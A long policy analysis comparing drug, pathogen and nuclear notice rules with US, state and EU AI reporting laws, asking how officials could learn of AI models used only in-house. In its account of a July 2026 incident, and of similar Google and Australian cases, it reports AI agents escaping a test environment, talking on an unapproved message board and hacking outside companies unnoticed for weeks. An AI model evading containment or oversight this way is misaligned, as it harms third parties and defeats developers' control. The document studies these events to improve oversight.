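| Las Vegas house | About 2 years | A house cleaner | One arrest |

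An inspection by the responsible agency uncovered only one of the seven cases. This is partly because of where inspectors go. The Federal Select Agent Program's 196 inspections in 2024 covered laboratories that had registered or applied to register. Registration did not guarantee discovery, since Texas A&M and Dugway were both registered and subject to inspection.

Employees did not do much better at exposing violations. Several of Zhu's workers testified that they knew they were deceiving customers but went along because they feared losing their jobs or being hurt by him. The government's confidential reporting systems for concerns about select agents have received at most five reports a year since 2015.

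The table probably makes inspectors look worse than they are, because problems they catch early seldom make the news. Anderson-Samways and Acharya count about ten laboratories whose registrations the programme had suspended or revoked by 2016, when about 300 were registered. In 2024 the programme told the FBI of two cases in which a laboratory had found agents outside its registered space or missing from its inventory. Both cases resemble the NIH smallpox discovery, but few people have heard of them.

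The outsiders had all encountered some effect of the work. Patients had side effects, a customer had useless tests, and a laboratory had a culture that should not have grown. An AI model used only inside a company has no patients or customers, and it takes up no visible space beyond the company's existing data centre. Outsiders might notice it only if it acted beyond the company's own systems, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. If the biological and medical cases are any guide, an undeclared model could therefore stay hidden longer than an undeclared laboratory, though its developer would also have many more technically expert employees who might speak up.

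These seven cases were chosen because they are well documented, so they can't show how many laboratories or sponsors fail to notify. Their lags are not a fair sample either, because the cases hidden longest are the most likely to be missing. If two companies both started hiding a listed pathogen in 2020, and officials caught one in 2022 and the other in 2035, someone counting in 2026 would see a single case with a lag of two years, though the true average would be eight and a half. To estimate how many cases are missing, officials would have to search a random sample of places that have declared nothing, and none of the three regimes provides for that.

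## What makes people comply, and would the same levers work on an AI developer?

People mostly comply with a notice rule when the regulator controls something they will need later, or can count something physical. A drug company needs the FDA's approval to sell its drug, and a laboratory keeps its pathogens in freezers that inspectors can open. The Atomic Energy Act gives officials neither kind of leverage over someone who works out a nuclear secret alone. An AI developer is somewhere in between, because its chips and buildings are easy to count but it needs little from the government. Counting chips also doesn't show what a model is doing inside the company.

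### The FDA controls the next approval

The FDA has strong formal powers over research. Sponsors and investigators, the doctors who run trials, must let agency staff see and copy any trial record at reasonable times. The agency can disqualify an investigator who repeatedly or deliberately breaks the rules or submits false information. According to the eCFR, a disqualified investigator may no longer receive experimental drugs or run any trial that supports an application for an FDA-regulated product, including medical devices and tobacco. The agency also re-examines every application that contains the investigator's data, and it can withdraw an approved drug if the remaining data don't justify keeping it on sale. A sponsor can therefore lose a product because of one dishonest investigator, which gives sponsors a good reason to watch their investigators.

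A court can order a sponsor to stop a trial. Breaking the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is also a crime, with up to a year in prison for a first offence and up to three for a repeat offence or one meant to defraud or mislead. Few civil fines apply. eCFR's *Penalty adjustment and table*, which lists the fines available to the health department and its agencies, has no entry for starting a trial without an IND. It does list a fine of up to $15,107 for failing to send required information to the public trial registry, plus up to the same amount for each day the failure continues beyond thirty days after a warning.

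The FDA seldom needs its harsher tools. FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* covers 1,076 research inspections, of which 22, about 2%, were classed as "official action indicated", the most serious category. Those 22 included 15 of the 609 clinical investigators inspected and one of the 99 sponsors and contract research firms. The agency lists failure to submit an IND as a common fault at sponsors but gives no numbers. The metrics also don't count disqualifications, injunctions or prosecutions. Inspections have recovered since the pandemic, from around 650 in fiscal 2021 to more than 1,000 in both 2024 and 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA BIMO inspection trends*.

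*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) gives a better explanation of why companies comply. A drug company usually has several products in development and earns more from new ones than old ones, partly because of patents. Even a very profitable company therefore keeps needing the FDA's approval, which a good reputation with the agency can speed up. Health insurers also generally pay only for recognised products from licensed providers, so an illegal drug is hard to sell even when no inspector is looking.

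If this explanation is right, companies should become less diligent once they have their approval, and there is some evidence that they do. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The companies had promised 85 further studies, and five years later they had completed 26 (31%). Some of the others may have been slow for innocent reasons, such as trouble finding patients. The FDA can now fine a company up to $377,701 for each breach of its duties after approval, but withdrawing a drug is much harder than refusing to approve it, because patients and doctors come to rely on it.

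The lever doesn't work on someone who never intends to ask for approval, or who hopes to get around the FDA altogether, like the researcher who injected patients in Illinois hotel rooms.

### Laboratories depend on supply and registration

The select agent rules control supply. Because officials must authorise every transfer, an honest supplier will turn away an unregistered customer. Suppliers can't stop a laboratory that already has the pathogen in an old freezer or grows it from a sample.

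Inspections cover some of that gap. Anderson-Samways and Acharya report that inspectors return at least once between the three-yearly renewals, often unannounced, to check the premises and records and interview staff. The laboratory must be able to account for what it holds. Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* treats an inventory too inaccurate to permit this as a serious violation, along with refusing to let inspectors in. Officials can order an immediate stop to work in one room, or by one researcher, without closing the whole laboratory. The Federal Select Agent Program used its other tools sparingly in 2024:

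| Tool | Effect | Use in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corrective action plan | Gives a laboratory with serious or repeated faults more than the usual 30 days to fix them | 1 new plan |
| Suspension | Stops work, though the laboratory may keep its agents in secure storage | None |
| Revocation | Ends the registration | None |
| Referral for a fine | Up to $435,272 for an individual or $870,549 for an organisation | 1 |
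| Notice to the FBI | May lead to a criminal investigation | 14 |
| Confidential hotline | Lets anyone report a concern | 1 report |

These are still the maximum fines. The health department's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026) listed them in January, and the White House budget office then cancelled the 2026 increase, according to Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026* (2026). Possessing a select agent without registering can also bring up to five years in prison, or ten for someone the law bars from access.

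Actual fines have been much smaller. Gregory Demske, a senior lawyer for the health department's inspector general, told a hearing in July 2015 that his office had received 68 cases since 2002 and found violations in 30 of them. *Select Agent Program*, an encyclopedia article, reports that the violators paid about $2.4 million in total. If that includes the $1 million from Texas A&M, the other 29 cases averaged less than $50,000 each. Since 2015 officials have referred between zero and seven organisations a year for possible fines.

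Laboratories probably fear a suspension more than a fine because it stops their research, and even a rare suspension can keep other laboratories careful. But a quiet year like 2024 could mean that laboratories behaved well, that inspectors missed problems, or that inspectors preferred persuasion.

The programme also controls how laboratories leave it. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 organisations gave up their registrations, and each had to document that it had destroyed its agents or transferred them to a registered laboratory.

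### Nuclear secrecy has heavy penalties and no inspectors

The Atomic Energy Act carries the harshest penalties of the three regimes. Someone who passes on Restricted Data intending to injure the United States can go to prison for life, while someone who has reason to believe the data will be used to do so faces up to ten years and a $50,000 fine. The government can also ask a court to block a disclosure, as it did against *The Progressive* in 1979.

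The punishment for failing to report a nuclear invention is much lighter. The Act sets no specific penalty, so a prosecutor would probably have to use its general provision on wilful violations, which allows up to two years in prison and a $5,000 fine. The prosecutor would also have to show that the inventor knew about the duty and chose to ignore it. No official routinely checks private researchers for unreported inventions, so a case would be unlikely to reach a prosecutor. Officials can control plutonium and enriched uranium much more easily, because they can license, weigh and inspect them.

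A severe penalty can't make up for this lack of detection. A $1 million fine that an offender has a 1% chance of paying costs $10,000 on average, less than many companies would pay to avoid a month's delay. Prison is different because few executives would treat even a small chance of it as a business expense, but it deters them only if they believe the chance is real.

### What does an AI developer need from the government?

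As of December 2026, US law doesn't require a developer to get permission before releasing a model, so AI developers have no equivalent of the next approval that a drug company needs. The government has other things that developers want, but it could use them as leverage over only some developers, some of the time.

A federal agency could refuse to buy from a company that hadn't declared its in-house models, but a company that disliked the condition could decline the work. Grant conditions on risky biology have the same limit. Export licences matter to a developer that wants to put advanced chips in certain foreign countries, but not to one that builds only at home. Within the United States, developers buy or rent chips from private companies without a federal licence. A new data centre needs building permits and a connection to the power grid, but these usually come from local officials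 and utilities, who have no particular reason to ask about AI research.

Fines would have to be much larger for an AI developer than the ones laboratories face. For a company with revenue of $500 million a year, the maximum select agent fine is about fifteen hours of revenue. An order to stop using a model would hurt far more, especially if the company's own engineers relied on it. Such an order is probably the closest equivalent to suspending a laboratory, but officials could give it only if they knew the model existed.

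Congress could create a release gate, but Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the conditions for one exist yet. They think the biggest obstacles are the difficulty of enforcing rules on testing and development and the lack of established warning signs for catastrophic risk. Even a workable gate would not cover a model that its developer never released.

Control over sales might still give officials some influence over in-house work. Suppose a company uses model A internally to help build model B, and then wants to sell B. Officials could refuse to consider B unless the company had declared A before using it. The company would then have a commercial reason to declare A, much as a drug sponsor has a reason to keep its trial records in order. This would give officials leverage today, because developers need customers to help pay for their computing. The leverage would weaken if a company could earn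 more by keeping its best model to itself, for instance to do research or trade on financial markets, because it might then never apply to release B.

### What could an inspector check?

Without a release gate, a notice rule would depend more on the second kind of lever, which is counting things.

| What to check | What it could establish | What it could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips and data centres | Which companies can train very large models | What the chips are doing |
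| Training runs | When a large run started and how much computing it used | Small runs, and changes to a model after training |
| Copies of weights | Whether a declared model is where the company says it is | Copies the company didn't declare |
| Access logs | Which employees and programs used a model, and when | Use on systems without logs, or with altered ones |
| Staff testimony | What employees use models for, and whether this matches the records | Whatever staff don't know or won't say |

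A model's weights are the nearest equivalent to a vial of pathogen, and they are harder to track. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which an employee could carry on a pocket-sized drive. Copying the file leaves the original unchanged. An inspector could record a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code computed from its contents, and later check whether a running model matched. But even a little further training changes the fingerprint, so the check would identify only exact copies. A developer couldn't prove that it had deleted every copy of a model the way a laboratory leaving the select agent programme can show inspectors an empty freezer.

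Access logs and staff testimony are more promising, because an in-house model that does a lot of work leaves many records and many people know about it. Employees could also explain the records. But the select agent hotlines are little used, so inspectors would probably learn more by interviewing staff themselves, as they do in laboratories, than by relying on volunteers to come forward.

Unannounced visits could help an inspector catch missing logs or an undeclared system. They would do less to reveal a model's dangerous abilities, because a company can train its models to pass safety tests long before an inspector arrives.

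An inspector also can't check records that a company never made. Carpenter and Ezell say that AI developers' documentation is inconsistent and incomplete, and that some may not write up their internal tests in detail. The FDA requires a sponsor to record every shipment of an experimental drug and to keep its trial records for at least two years after approval, or after the trials end if the drug fails. An AI notice rule would probably need a similar record-keeping duty for inspections to be of much use.

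### Are large computing sites enough?

The argument for watching computing sites is that nobody can train a leading model in an inconspicuous building, because the work needs huge numbers of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that a company renting computing power might find it hard to hide a large training run from its provider, even if it told the government nothing. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) estimates that leading models cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and that five to ten US companies build them. That would be a manageable number for a regulator to deal with.

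This is a strong argument that officials could identify the main developers, but it works less well for individual models. Some developers train models in their own data centres (as Google does with Gemini, using its own chips), so no independent provider would notice the training. Carpenter and Ezell also warn that strict rules in one country could push computing sites to places with weaker rules.

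The amount of computing used in training has also become a poorer guide to what a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is OpenAI's o1, a September 2024 model that learned to work through a problem before answering. Such a model does better on many tasks when it has more computing time to think. OpenAI also released smaller versions, and within months one of these, o3-mini, matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding. A regulator that looked only for the largest training runs would probably have missed the small models. An inspector has the same difficulty judging a model from the size of the site where it was trained.

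Watching the sites where companies run their models becomes more useful, though, as the models' abilities depend more on computing at the time of use. It is better for detecting automated research than misuse by insiders, because thousands of AI agents doing research at once need a lot of chips, while one employee using one copy to design a cyberattack needs very few. Distinguishing research from ordinary customer traffic still requires the company's records.

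Ball and Ramakrishnan think regulation should focus on the company. Their rules would cover a large developer's activities as a whole, including how it protects its technical secrets and whether it watches for insiders sabotaging its safety systems. This fits what inspectors can establish, because they can link a large site to a company much more reliably than to a model. Banking works similarly. Carpenter and Ezell note that regulators see hundreds or even thousands of indicators about each bank every quarter, far more than anyone collects about AI developers.

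Physical counts could then help check what a company declared. A hypothetical site with 100,000 chips supplies 2.4 million chip-hours a day. The company declares 1.5 million hours for training and 800,000 for customers, leaving 100,000 for repairs and idle time. If it were secretly running research agents on 30,000 chips, it would have to disguise 720,000 hours a day, or 30% of the total. It might label them as customer traffic, but an inspector could compare that figure with the company's sales. A secret model on 1,000 chips would use only 1% of the hours. Training runs often fail and restart, as Ball and Ramakrishnan note, so a discrepancy that small could easily pass for wasted work.

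## What must AI developers already report about models they use only in-house?

No US law requires an AI developer to tell the government before it starts using a new model in-house. California makes large developers send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but a company can use a model for months before the next summary is due. European rules can require notice while a model is still in training, but they may not cover a model used only in-house. The US federal government required similar reports under a 2023 order, dropped the requirement in January 2025, and now relies on voluntary agreements.

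| Rule | Trigger | Who must hear | Deadline | Lead time for an in-house model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53, risk summaries | The calendar | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer picks | Usually negative, to about −90 days on the standard schedule |
| California SB 53, incidents | Serious harm, or certain kinds of deception by a model | The same office | 15 days after discovery | Negative |
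| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | A state office | 72 hours | Negative |
| Illinois SB 315 audits, from 2028 | The calendar | An independent auditor | Once a year | Negative |
| EU AI Act | Training that uses more than 10²⁵ calculations | European Commission | Two weeks after the developer meets the threshold, or knows that it will | Often positive, if the Act applies |
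| 2023 US order, repealed | Plans for training that uses more than 10²⁶ calculations | Commerce Department | Quarterly, under a rule the department never finished | Positive |

### California's summaries

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, counting any later fine-tuning. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training such a model, so the Act can cover it before the model exists, but starting a training run doesn't itself require a notice. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

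Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights and manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the people overseeing it. The framework must also explain how the company reviews those risks when it decides whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The Act therefore calls for a review at about the right time, but the company does it alone and need not tell the state the result until later. The public report on a model's risks isn't due until release, because the Act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party.

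A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

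Suppose a company sends a summary on 1 February 2027 and its staff start using a new model the next day. If the next summary goes out on 1 May, the lead time is −88 days. On a six-month schedule, it would be −180 days. If the company had assessed the model in January and included it in the February summary, the lead time would happen to be one day.

Companies have a good deal of discretion over what they report and when. The state's information depends on what the company assessed. The company's own framework should require it to assess something, but the company wrote that framework. The Act doesn't define a reasonable schedule, and it gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to demand the full assessment, visit the company or halt the work. The office may pass incident reports to the federal government, but the Act doesn't list the risk summaries among the documents it may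 share this way.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, describes the approach as trusting companies to manage risks while government bodies check their claims. So far, little of this checking covers in-house models. The report also says California still needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure it learns enough about serious incidents.

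Incident reports have firmer deadlines. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within fifteen days of discovering it, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police, if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use, so the rule covers unreleased models. Developers submit both kinds of report through a page run by the state's cybersecurity centre, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

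The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is close to the top fine under the select agent rules. Only the state attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause applies only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the clause sets no fine for those that fail to do so.

Employees may alert the government sooner than the company does. SB 53 protects staff who tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, and they need not wait for the company's next quarterly summary. But this protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees, such as an engineer who happens to notice something odd, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

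### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, and Ziosi's report credits California's SB 53 with inspiring them. The New York legislature amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53, and the amended Act appears to require the same summaries of internal-use risk. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

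New York's 72-hour deadline is a fifth as long as California's, but it still begins only after something has gone wrong. New York's register of large developers is more useful for early warning, because officials will at least know which companies to ask. However, it lists only companies, so a registered developer can start using a new model in-house without updating its entry.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor could find that a company had broken its own rules on internal use, but with one audit a year, the discovery might come almost a year after the breach.

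### Europe's two-week notice

Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires notice earlier than any other AI law now in force. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, once its training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that it will meet it. A company plans a large training run well in advance, so it will often know before the run begins.

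Suppose a company crosses the threshold unexpectedly on 1 March, notifies the Commission on 15 March, finishes training on 30 April and starts using the model in-house the next day. The lead time is 47 days, more than a drug sponsor has to give. If the company had instead crossed the threshold on the last day of training, started using the model the next day and taken the full two weeks to report, the lead time would be −13 days.

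In the notice, the developer shows that its model meets the threshold and may argue that the model is safe despite its size. Unlike an IND, the notice isn't a safety file, and the developer doesn't have to wait for a reply. The Commission can fine a developer that breaks these rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million in California.

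The Act mainly covers models that developers place on the European market, and how far it applies to models a company keeps in-house is disputed. A company that expects to sell its model in Europe has good reason to notify early, but one that plans to use it only for its own research could argue that it has nothing to report.

### What federal officials can ask for

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, came closer to a pre-use notice than any state law has. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government collect information from industry. Companies had to report their plans to train the largest models, how they protected the training and the weights, and the results of their safety tests. The threshold was 10²⁶ calculations, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order covered any company that intended to train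 such a model, even if it didn't plan to release it.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required companies to report every quarter on any large training run under way or planned for the next six months, and to answer the department's questions within 30 days. A company that already planned to start training on 1 June would have had to report this by mid-January, more than four months ahead. The department would have had no power to refuse permission.

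The department never finished the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. The order lasted less than fifteen months, so it is weak evidence on whether such reports would have been useful. It does show that a trigger based on planned computing can produce a notice before a model exists.

The remaining arrangements are mostly voluntary. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The agreements gave government testers access to major new models before and after public release. This testing can show officials a powerful model early, but it follows the company's release plans, so testers may not see a model the company doesn't plan to release.

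The administration also seems to put informal pressure on releases. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 policy framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says officials are "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, some companies effectively need approval to release a model, even though no statute requires it. That might persuade them to brief officials about a model they want to sell, much as drug companies seek the FDA's advice before they file, but it gives them little reason to mention a model they plan to use only in-house.

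On 29 September 2026 several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of any kind. Reuters reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

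The Accord may cover in-house use better than the testing agreements do, because auditors and safety teams could both examine unreleased models. But an auditor ordinarily reports to the client, not the government, and unless the January standards require otherwise, officials may learn only that an audit took place.

### The July 2026 break-in as a test

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The AI agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI, note that one of the two models behind the agents was unreleased. The incident is a good test of the reporting rules because it involved an in-house model, a real victim and a well-documented sequence of events.

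| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 11–13 July | The agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a breach and says it has told law enforcement |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the activity to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 23 July | News reports say the White House is monitoring the incident |
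| 10 August | A California official says that the state's law did not require a report |

The dates for OpenAI's actions come from its August technical report. The victim, Hugging Face, notified the authorities first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that it had reported the matter to law enforcement agencies, and KQED reports that it had stopped the intrusion by itself days before OpenAI realised where the attack came from. If the dangerous act began on 11 July, the lead time was at best −5 days, and at that stage officials knew of a break-in but not that an OpenAI model was responsible. Measured to OpenAI's public statement, the lead time was −10 days, though OpenAI may have briefed federal officials privately a little earlier. *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026) shows that the White House was following the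 case by 23 July.

The starting date also favours OpenAI. Otto (2026), in *OpenAI*, reports that the company traced the agents' behaviour back to May, so at least 51 days passed before the public announcement.

No AI law appears to have required OpenAI to report any of this to a US authority. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, and the federal order had ended long before. SB 53 was in force, but Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

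The Act's definition explains why. A critical safety incident is one of four things: someone gains access to a model's weights and a person is hurt or killed as a result; a catastrophic risk actually causes harm; a developer loses control of a model and a person is hurt or killed; or a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt in July, and although the Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without human oversight, the attack would have had to cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, to count.

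Deception is the only remaining category that might have fitted. The agents had communicated through a message board that OpenAI hadn't approved, and they got past the limits of their test environment. The Act excludes deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. A lawyer could argue either way, and anyone arguing that the incident qualified would also have to show that it materially increased catastrophic risk. This makes the rule poorly suited for a company to apply during an emergency.

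The select agent rules would have been much clearer, because they require laboratories to report every release, even a harmless one. A comparable AI rule would require developers to report whenever a model got out of its test environment, so officials would see near misses as well as disasters.

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill by the same author, Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to report within 72 hours any incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own initiative, so it might have covered the break-in. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener thinks Newsom should have signed the bill.

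A shorter deadline would have made little difference in July, however. Had SB 53 applied, OpenAI's fifteen days would have run from 19 July to 3 August. A 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 22 July, a day after the company made the incident public. Most of the delay came earlier, while the agents were active and OpenAI hadn't noticed. Requiring notice before the test might have done more. OpenAI would have had to describe an unreleased model, a plan to test its hacking ability with some safeguards off, and the barriers meant to contain it. Officials might have asked good questions about the barriers, or they might have let the test through as routine.

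ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) lists several other such cases, including one in which a Google model hacked three companies during a test in May. Google disclosed this after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*. Its disclosure followed OpenAI's, so it came at least seven weeks after the test. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics portal on 18 June and that the company took too long to reveal it. As with the hidden laboratories and drug trials, outsiders did much to bring these cases to light.

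The incident changed OpenAI's public position. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 but asked California to strengthen the law on 21 August 2026. OpenAI wanted the state to require developers to tighten their security and to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computers. The article also quotes an expert who thinks smaller competitors would find such costs harder to bear, so the request may be partly self-interested. The proposed changes would make companies more likely to catch an incident early, but would not by themselves require companies to tell the state about a model before using it.

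California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, responded by suing OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company's lack of safeguards led to the break-in, as CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports. A lawsuit can punish a company after the event and might make others more careful, but officials can't learn from it what another company is running in its data centre now.

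### Quarterly filings on automated research

The ARI framework would create a federal reporting duty specifically for in-house work. It covers developers that have started training a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. It defines "deployment" to include internal use, so its safety standards would apply even to a model that only its developer uses.

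Its main new feature is a set of confidential filings on automated AI research, the use of AI models to build and improve AI models. ARI modeled the filings on the reports that listed companies send to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Each developer would file every quarter, and also within four business days of discovering a material change in how far it had automated its research.

Most filings would be based on figures that an examiner could audit, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work in each category of research. Developers could add their own estimates, such as how many researchers' work the AI was doing, but only as a supplement. They would also report how much of the AI's output people checked, and whether those people had enough time and information to check it properly.

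Automated research is singled out because it could make every other danger arrive sooner, perhaps before regulators can revise their standards. ARI also thinks the filings would help settle the dispute over whether automated research will lead to runaway progress or stall. Companies now hold the evidence and have commercial reasons to keep it private, which is a good argument for collecting it even if officials never use it to stop anything.

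It is weaker as an early warning. Suppose a company hands a large part of its research to AI agents on Thursday 4 March 2027 and recognises the change as material that day. Its filing is due on Wednesday 10 March, so the lead time is −6 days. If the company decides that the change isn't material, it can wait until its quarterly filing to report it. ARI would let regulators set the deadline for that filing. If they copied the 40 days after the quarter ends that large listed companies get, a change made on 1 January could go unreported until 10 May, a lead time of −129 days.

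Developers would face penalties for knowingly filing false statements or failing to keep the required records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone. That should make honest reporting easier. Examiners could also inspect the records behind a filing, which would address the main weakness of California's summaries.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He proposed, among other measures, that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with the same sort of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this on its own and has begun working with such evaluators.

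*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines federal legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. The speed limits include a waiting period before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) highlights Amodei's disclosure of a training delay. Officials get this kind of information only if a company volunteers it.

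These ideas go further than Anthropic's previous plan, the June 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which called for regular risk reports and outside evaluation. According to The Decoder, that plan called for a risk report at least every six months and notice of serious security incidents within fifteen days. On that schedule, officials would learn about an in-house model no sooner than they do under California's rules.

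An embedded evaluator, like an employee, could learn of a new model before anyone used it. Whether the government would learn of it too depends on whom the evaluator must tell and how soon. Federal inspectors at nuclear plants report to the regulator that employs them, but an evaluator from a non-profit has no such duty unless a law or contract creates one. A company might also insist on confidentiality before letting an evaluator in.

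Access also doesn't guarantee that anyone will notice a problem. OpenAI's own staff had all the access they needed in May, June and early July, but they didn't detect what the agents were doing until 19 July. A few outsiders would probably have missed it too, unless their whole job was to look for such behaviour.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it shouldn't shield a company from lawsuits. But he considers the standards that Anthropic offers as a model for other companies "woefully inadequate", which is a reason for a law to do more than copy what leading companies already do.

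### How the proposals differ from the drug rule

| | Drug rule (IND) | ARI's framework | Amodei's outline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When officials hear | Before the first human dose | Every quarter, and within four business days of discovering a material change | Depends on when assessments are due and what evaluators must pass on |
| Must the company wait? | Yes, thirty days | No | Yes, before a much stronger model helps build its successor |
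| Who can stop the work? | The FDA | Senior federal officials, for 72 hours unless they go to court | The government, for risky training |

ARI's filings resemble the reports a drug sponsor makes during a trial, without the notice it gives before the trial starts. Officials would learn much more about automated research over time than they know now, but they would hear of each development only after it had begun.

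The powers to stop work differ too. The FDA can put a trial on hold because the application lacks information. Under ARI's proposal, officials would need to show a court substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to keep an emergency order in place, and they would rarely have that evidence about a model they had just learned about. Part of ARI's answer is that each company's framework would already set out the conditions for stopping, and that a company should halt while a dispute over its safeguards continues.

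Both proposals could include a notice before use without much redesign. ARI would require each framework to specify "at what point the developer notifies federal authorities" about a given risk. The regulator, which would set minimum standards for those frameworks, could require that notice before a model's first use in AI research. Under Amodei's outline, Congress could require a company to send officials its risk assessment before using a model in-house, instead of on a fixed schedule. The company would have to do the assessment anyway, so most of the extra burden would be finishing it on time and, if officials wanted a review period, waiting for them.

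## What event in AI research could set off a notice?

No event in AI research is as good a trigger for a notice as the first dose of a drug or a vial in a freezer. A plan for a large training run comes early, but officials can learn little from it about what the model will be able to do. A worrying test result is more informative, but it often comes after staff have started using the model. The best trigger is probably the moment when a company lets a model change the company's own systems, because the company picks that date and its access records should show it.

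### Why a dose and a vial work

A drug's sponsor plans the first human dose in advance, so the law can require a filing thirty days before it, and the drug poses little danger to the public until then. Clinics, ethics boards and patients all take part, so a secret first dose is fairly hard to arrange. More basically, Carpenter and Ezell point out that a drug is a definite thing. Every patient in a trial takes the same molecule, so regulators can pool the results and know what they are judging.

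A pathogen is nearly as definite a trigger. A laboratory either holds Ebola virus or doesn't, and it must amend its certificate before it starts a new kind of work with the virus. The nuclear invention report has a much worse trigger, because the 180 days begin when the inventor realises that a discovery is useful. Nobody else can see that happen, and the inventor can't know the date in advance.

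An AI trigger that depends on a discovery would have the same problem, but one that depends on a decision could require notice before the decision takes effect.

### Three gaps in the current rules

In January 2026 Kwon and Casper compared the EU AI Act and its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps in all of them: the scope is unclear, systems that keep changing are assessed only once, and regulators depend on what companies tell them.

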